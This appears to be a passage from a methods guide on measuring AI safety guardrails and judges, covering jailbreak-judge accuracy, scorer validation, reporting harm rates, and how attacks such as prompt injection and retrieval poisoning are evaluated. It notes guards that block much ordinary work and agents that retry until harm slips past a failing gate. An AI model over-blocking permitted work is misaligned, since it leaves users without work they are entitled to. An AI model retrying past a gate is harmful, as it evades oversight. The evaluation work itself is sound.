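Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new conversation barely affected its rating. The bias came from the action's place in the conversation, and in the code tests it was much weaker when another model had written the patch. A developer who tests such a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources could therefore measure 0.99 and then get 0.89 in use. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

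The remedy is to copy the record into a new conversation, which takes a little more compute. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown. A new conversation also removes only this bias, because the model still has the same training and the same gaps.

### Checking judges against human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority decided whether it was harmful. One judge was a classifier that the developers of HarmBench trained for this job, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a short prompt. *Precision* is the share of a judge's flagged answers that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful answers that it flags. The last column is calculated from these figures.

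| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers reported as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers would give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the prompt, and larger models would probably do better, so the figures for the three general models are not typical of language-model judges.

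Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. It does not correct Qwen2.5-7B's 8%, which is too low because the model misses most of the harm. Gao acknowledges this limitation.

The correction is risky behind a gate because precision falls when harm is rare. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers, so behind the 2% gate it would flag about 17% of the reckless policy's cases and 16% of the careful one's. The harmless answers in Gao's set were replies to harmful requests, so answers to ordinary requests should cause fewer false alarms, but an evaluator has to measure the false-alarm rate on the benchmark's own cases.

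The classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's test was measured on a validation set that its own developers assembled. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts labelled a different set of answers and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The classifier matched their labels on only 78.3% of the answers, largely because it wrongly flagged many of the 100 harmless examples.

An overall agreement rate can also hide large differences between types of harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated scorer against 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. But the scorer missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. A model that is weak mainly in biology would therefore look safer than it is.

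### Keeping the answer out of the measurement

Some recent studies have used simple precautions that a benchmark developer can copy.

*AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) records where each label comes from. The tool, Ajar, tests a gate on tool calls that an agent could have made but didn't, and measures how many unnecessary calls the gate would allow. It generated 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. AgentDojo's own success checks confirmed the labels of 2,822 of these calls (27.0%), and Ajar's rules supplied the rest of the labels. The confirmed share was 41.0% in the banking tasks and 18.2% in the office tasks.

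With this record, a reader can see how much of the score depends on Sharma and colleagues' judgment and could recompute the score from the confirmed labels alone. If the two scores agreed, that would be only partly reassuring, because AgentDojo can confirm labels only for calls that carry out an attack and for changes that the task requires. It can't confirm labels for calls that only read data.

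They also disclose that, in one configuration, one of the gates receives a history of past permissions that they built from the labels used for scoring. They divided the tasks so that no task's own labels appeared in the history used to judge it.

*Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) tests whether language-model agents editing a server's settings remove an encryption method designed to withstand future quantum computers. The score is based only on the edited file, not on the agent's account of what it did. The scorer passes the file to the server software's own parser and checks the resulting list of methods.

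Han classes each run as a downgrade, clean or invalid. A file is invalid if the software can't read it or if its effect depends on the connection. Han counts invalid files as neither successful attacks nor successful defences. This matters because broken output is easy to misclassify. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash gave unreadable answers to 153 reworded prompts. The 7.6% in the table above excludes these answers, and counting them as changed verdicts would raise it to 26.6%.

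Two annotators who didn't know the scorer's results labelled 216 cases covering its possible verdicts. They disagreed on 3 of 648 judgments, and the scorer matched their final labels in every case. Han notes that because the annotators applied the same written rule as the scorer, this agreement shows that the program follows the rule, but not that the rule captures everything that matters. A scorer can follow its rule correctly and still miss failures. In another of Han's tests, checking only the settings file detected two of six losses of protection, while checking real connections detected all six.

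In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) measure an attack's risk without using its outcome. They studied agents that read a planted instruction and later took a sensitive action, such as sending an email. Their measure counts the recorded steps connecting the two, including shortcuts such as a note that the agent saved early and reopened just before acting. They calculated it for all 454 eligible pairs of planted text and sensitive action, whether or not the attack had worked.

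Tracing connections in every pair, not only in successful attacks, made it possible to test whether short paths predicted success. The two models whose attack rates allowed the test showed no clear relationship. Tracing only successful attacks would have made short paths seem dangerous because of how the cases were chosen.

### Validating a scorer on what the gate let through

An evaluator can't tell from a general set of labelled answers whether a scorer shares the guardrail's errors, so they need labels for cases that passed the guardrail. Most of those cases are harmless, and labelling all of them is rarely practical. The procedure below focuses the labelling on the cases where it is most useful.

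1. Write down what counts as harm before reading the gate's rules, and decide how to treat unreadable or unfinished runs.
2. Collect every case that the gate let through and run the finished scorer on them.
3. Label all the cases that the scorer flagged and a random sample of those it cleared. If there are several types of harm, sample each separately, because the scorer may be much worse at one of them.
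4. Mix the two groups, and remove the model's name, the scorer's verdict and any messages from the gate. Have two people label the cases independently.
5. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and keep the original labels. Also relabel some of the cases on which the scorer and the people agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it.
6. Scale up the harm found in the cleared sample to estimate how much the scorer missed.

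In the example from the start of this section, suppose the reckless policy runs on 10,000 cases and the gate blocks no harmless cases. The gate lets through 4,120 cases, 120 of them harmful. The evaluator labels 500 of the cases that each scorer cleared.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged, all of them harmful | 108 | 24 |
| Cases cleared | 4,012 | 4,096 |
| Harmful cases found in 500 of those cleared | 2 | 12 |
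| Estimated harm missed | 16 | 98 |
| Estimated share of harm caught | 87% | 20% |
| 95% interval for that share | 65% to 96% | 12% to 30% |

About 600 labels are enough to distinguish the two scorers, although they had the same accuracy on harm in general. If the policy were more careful or the gate were better, harm would be rarer and the sample would have to be larger. A script that always violates can supply more harmful cases, but they may not resemble the ones the policy produces.

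The estimate can also correct the measured harm rate. If *s* is the share of harm the scorer catches and *f* is the share of harmless cases it flags, the corrected rate is

(measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For scorer B, which raised no false alarms, the correction raises the measured 0.24% to 1.2%, and the uncertainty in *s* gives a range of about 0.8% to 2%. When *s* is close to *f*, the scorer can hardly distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, and no correction can make the result reliable.

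If the evaluator changes the scorer after reading its mistakes, the new version needs to be tested on new cases, for the reasons given in the section on selection. A new gate or policy also requires a fresh sample, because different harm will get through.

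## Reporting the result and judging a published one

Readers need six counts, each with its denominator and an interval, to tell whether the policy or the gate kept the harm low. Even an accurate harm rate doesn't show this on its own.

Two invented systems are both advertised as having a harm rate of 0%. System A has a careful policy, so its gate rarely has to block an action, while System B has a reckless policy and its gate has to block many. Each system attempts 500 hostile and 500 ordinary tasks, and a separate scorer checks the outcomes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each task involves one action that the gate checks.

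| Report | Divide by | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | Scored hostile tasks | 5 of 498 = 1.0% (0.4% to 2.3%) | 288 of 480 = 60% (56% to 64%) |
| Harmful proposals blocked | Harmful proposals | 5 of 5 = 100% (at least 55%) | 288 of 288 = 100% (at least 99%) |
| Harm that got through | Scored hostile tasks | 0 of 498 = 0% (at most 0.6%) | 0 of 480 = 0% (at most 0.6%) |
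| False blocks | Harmless proposals in ordinary tasks | 5 of 500 = 1.0% (0.4% to 2.3%) | 60 of 500 = 12% (9% to 15%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | All ordinary tasks | 450 of 500 = 90% (87% to 92%) | 400 of 500 = 80% (76% to 83%) |
| Invalid or unscored runs | All hostile tasks started | 2 of 500 = 0.4% (0.1% to 1.4%) | 20 of 500 = 4.0% (2.6% to 6.1%) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals, or one-sided 95% bounds where the count is zero or complete. Every ordinary run received a score.

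These results show that System A's policy proposes far less harm. They give little evidence about its gate, because a gate that misses nearly half of all harmful proposals could still catch five out of five. The evidence for System B's gate is much stronger, at least for the kinds of harm that System B's policy proposes. Nobody has tested System A's policy with System B's gate, which might be the best combination.

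### If the gate fails on 5% of calls

Suppose each gate times out on 5% of calls, and the software lets those calls through unchecked. The table shows the expected number of harmful outcomes in 10,000 hostile tasks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of calls go through unchecked | 5 | 300 |
| The same, but the agent tries up to ten times | 40 | 2,400 |
| Gate switched off | 100 | 6,000 |

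The second row assumes that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An agent that keeps trying then succeeds in 40% of the tasks in which it proposes harm.

If the software blocks calls during a timeout, harm does not increase, but the share of ordinary tasks completed falls to about 86% for System A and 76% for System B. A report should therefore include what happens when the gate fails.

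### What each missing number hides

The two systems look equally safe if a report omits the number of harmful proposals. Omitting the number of blocks credits the gate with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway, as more than half of Jing's forbidden commands apparently did. Vendors are more likely to publish the blocks and leave out the harm that got through, which makes a gate that stops 288 of 400 harmful proposals look as good as one that stops 288 of 288.

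Reporting a result without false blocks favours gates that block too much. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) measured false blocks on six ordinary capability benchmarks. A language model serving as the guard blocked between 17% and 54% of the harmless cases. On coding problems it blocked 51%, which lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports false blocks as counts. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, from which readers can calculate a rate of 1.8% and an interval of 1.3% to 2.6%.

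A low false-block rate doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its job. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with the defences that come with AgentDojo. One of these, tool filtering, removes tools before the task begins, so the agent can't propose calls to them even when the task requires it. A count of blocked calls wouldn't include these lost calls, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. Yu and colleagues' gate lowered the share by 8.3 points, or four of the 48 runs.

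Unscored runs matter most when the reported harm rate is zero. If all the unscored runs in the invented example ended in harm, the harm rate would be 0.4% for System A and 4% for System B. The report should also explain why runs went unscored, since a random crash is less worrying than a judge that refuses to read dangerous transcripts.

### Claiming that two policies are equal

A claim of equality requires the equivalence test that Tomek and colleagues recommend, in which the whole 90% interval must fall inside a margin set in advance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, bases the margin on the smallest difference that would matter. For a safety benchmark, that could be the smallest increase in harmful proposals that would change a buyer's choice of policy.

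Running both policies on the same tasks usually makes the interval narrower. If *b* tasks produce a harmful proposal only from the first policy and *c* only from the second, the difference over *n* tasks is d = (b − c)/n, and its approximate 90% interval is

d ± 1.645 × √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n]

Suppose both policies attempt 1,000 hostile tasks without a gate. Both propose harm in 160 tasks, only the first in 40, and only the second in 35. Their rates of proposing harm are 20.0% and 19.5%, and the evaluator has set a margin of two percentage points.

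| Data | Difference | 90% interval, in points | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, paired | 0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 | Yes |
| The same results, treated as separate samples | 0.5 points | −2.4 to 3.4 | No |
| 200 tasks, paired, with the same rates | 0.5 points | −2.7 to 3.7 | No |

A significance test would find no difference in any of these rows, but only the first supports a claim of equality.

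To have an 80% chance of passing when the policies are truly equal, the evaluator needs about 8.56 × D/m² tasks, where D is the share of tasks on which the policies disagree and m is the margin. With D = 7.5% and m = 2 points, that is about 1,600 tasks, so the evaluator with 1,000 was somewhat lucky to pass. The formula follows *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), but the constant there is 6.18, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing because the interval can cross the margin at either end.

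Singh audited 16 published claims that compressed language models, which need less memory, perform as well as the originals. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on. The claims may still be true, but readers can't check them.

He also found that models with identical scores often behave differently. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The two policies in the example also differ on 75 tasks. If one leaks bank details where the other sends spam, calling them equally safe would be misleading even though their rates are close. The report should therefore give the number of disagreements and the kinds of harm they involve.

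A wide margin makes equality easy to prove. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points and found that all 12 models it tested for equivalence did equally well in both languages. Four had a statistically detectable difference of up to 4.8 points, which a reader using a three-point margin might not have accepted as equal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one the data support. For the 1,000 paired tasks above, that margin would be about 1.9 points.

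Sometimes there are too few items to test for equivalence. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested for equivalence within two points on 1,037 questions but not on the 77-question official test, which was too small for that margin.

### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. *Measurement validity* means each rate measures its quantity accurately.

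They show that a published comparison of two jailbreaks fails the first condition. The reported success rates against Llama 2 13B were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, an older method. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each harmful prompt and submitted the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

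Chouldechova and colleagues tried 160 prompts from another study on Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. They asked each prompt 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The original study reported a success rate of 88% for its best jailbreak. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

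The second condition can fail even when everyone uses the same judge. In a constructed example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. It flags as harmful 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second system. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

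The prompts can also be invalid. Of ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in the set of 160, they found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

A guardrail can also break the first condition, since a gated rate for one model and an ungated rate for another don't estimate the same thing. Putting both models behind the same guardrail doesn't solve the problem. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested attacks that hid malicious instructions in tool descriptions. With a filter based on Llama Guard, attack success fell by 15.3% against GPT-4o but rose against a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study suggests that the filter's instructions may have interfered with Gemini's own refusals. Whatever the cause, scores measured behind such a filter don't show how the models would compare without it.

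### False blocks at the setting in use

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) surveys defences against retrieval poisoning, an attack in which someone plants false documents in the collection that a language model searches before answering. The defences try to filter those documents out.

Of 21 published evaluations, 12 do not report the false-positive rate (the share of clean documents the filter removes) at the setting the defence would actually use. The survey's table marks ten evaluations "No" and three others as partial, nominal only or not applicable, so the exact total depends on how one classifies those three. In any case, readers of about half the evaluations cannot tell how much clean material the defence discards to catch the poison.

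Kumar and Sahaym also show why a good ranking score can't replace that figure. They built a filter that gives each document a risk score and tested it on planted medical documents, then padded those documents to a normal length with shuffled words. After the padding, the filter's ranking score (AUROC) was still 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted documents, up from 0%. With the threshold reset to remove 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%.

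The hostile cases may be too easy. At least 8 of the 21 evaluations used planted documents that repeated the target question word for word. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question from one set of documents, the miss rate of their rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19% to 76%. Each of their test conditions used only 40 questions, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the omissions in the survey don't depend on that experiment.

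### Whether the records support the result

Even a complete set of numbers is hard to trust if nobody can trace it back to the runs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, July 2026) proposes scoring whether the saved records are enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. The full design covers eight properties of a decision, including what the agent did, what permission it had and what the monitor saw.

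The released program is simpler. It checks a record for twelve items, such as the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the scorer's identity, any errors and retries, and a way to replay the run. Each item gets 1 point if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the program averages the scores. A record with gaps in certain essential items can't get the top verdict, however high its average.

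Solozobov tried it on four existing records. A public coding session and a public web-research run each scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, scored 0.667, and an artificial example scored 0.833. None contained enough information to support a rerun under changed conditions, such as different permissions. Solozobov also compared two artificial records with the same conversation and the same recorded success. The basic record scored 0.542, and the one that added the exact model version and details of the scorer and its monitoring scored 0.667.

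A related check is whether an identified monitor scored every risky tool call. In another artificial pair of runs, the same monitor scored all three calls in one run and one of three in the other. A report that described both runs only as "monitored" would not show this difference.

This is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show how often published evaluations have inadequate records. Solozobov worked alone, chose the twelve items himself and ran no new models. The two public records were never meant as evidence for a safety claim. They had the same score but lacked different items, so the list of missing items is more informative than the average.

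The program checks whether information is present, not whether it is right. If the inbox benchmark's log names the mail filter as the scorer, the log gets full credit for that item, even though the filter is scoring its own decisions. A reader could at least notice the problem from the log.

### Questions for a reader who has only the paper

The table lists the questions in the order a reader should ask them. An answer in the last column is enough reason not to rank the models by safety.

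| | Question | Don't rank the models if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the claim about the policy, the gate or the whole system? | The results support only a claim about the gate or the system |
| 2 | What did each model do without the gate's intervention? | The paper gives only gated outcomes or combines the models |
| 3 | Who or what decided that harm had occurred? | The gate's verdict settles it, or the scorer's errors differ enough between models to change the order |
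| 4 | Did the models face the same tasks and attacks, with the same number of attempts? | Any of these differs |
| 5 | How many runs are missing or unscored? | Those runs could reverse the order |
| 6 | How large is the difference compared with its uncertainty? | The interval includes zero |
| 7 | How much ordinary work did each model complete? | The "safest" model does almost nothing |

For question 2, logs of harmful proposals can sometimes replace ungated runs, but only if the count accounts for how the policy reacts to blocks. For question 6, an interval that includes zero supports neither a ranking nor a claim that the results are tied.

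*LEANGUARD* (2026) is a good paper to try them on. It tests a guardrail for agents' tool calls, built with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. These are the combined results for six areas of work, leaving out medicine. Direct attacks come from the user, and indirect ones from material that the agent reads.

| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Successful direct attacks | 1,127 of 1,882 (59.9%) | 48 of 1,936 (2.5%) |
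| Successful indirect attacks | 382 of 2,488 (15.4%) | 109 of 2,439 (4.5%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 1,669 of 2,771 (60.2%) | 636 of 2,613 (24.3%) |

These results support a claim about the guardrail (question 1), but they can't show which model is safest (question 2) because they combine several models. Ranking the models would require each model's own results from the runs without the guardrail.

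The guardrail isn't the only component deciding what counts as harm (question 3). It inspects only tool calls, but the study also records attacks that don't need a tool call, such as getting the agent to misstate a bill. These attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without the guardrail and 30.2% with it. A scorer that relied only on the guardrail's verdicts couldn't have found them. This rules out the worst version of the fault, but it doesn't show how accurate the scorer is.

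The drop in these attacks ranged from 6.5 to 17.8 points across the models. A comparison with the guardrail on could therefore rank the models differently, even if they all faced the same attacks (question 4).

The denominators differ between the two conditions, so some runs are missing from one or the other (question 5). With the guardrail on, there are 158 fewer ordinary tasks. Even if the agents had completed all 158, the completion rate would be 28.7%, less than half the rate without the guardrail.

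The reduction in direct attacks is far too large to be due to chance (question 6). The usual 95% confidence interval for the 2.5% figure is 1.9% to 3.3%, though this is probably too narrow because several models faced similar cases.

The guardrail cut successful direct attacks by 96%, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks by 60%, which is a very large loss (question 7). Some of the protection may come simply from agents being unable to do much. The combined figures exclude the medical tasks because the guardrail denied patient registration there. Excluding them makes the other results easier to see, but a hospital considering this guardrail would need the medical results most.
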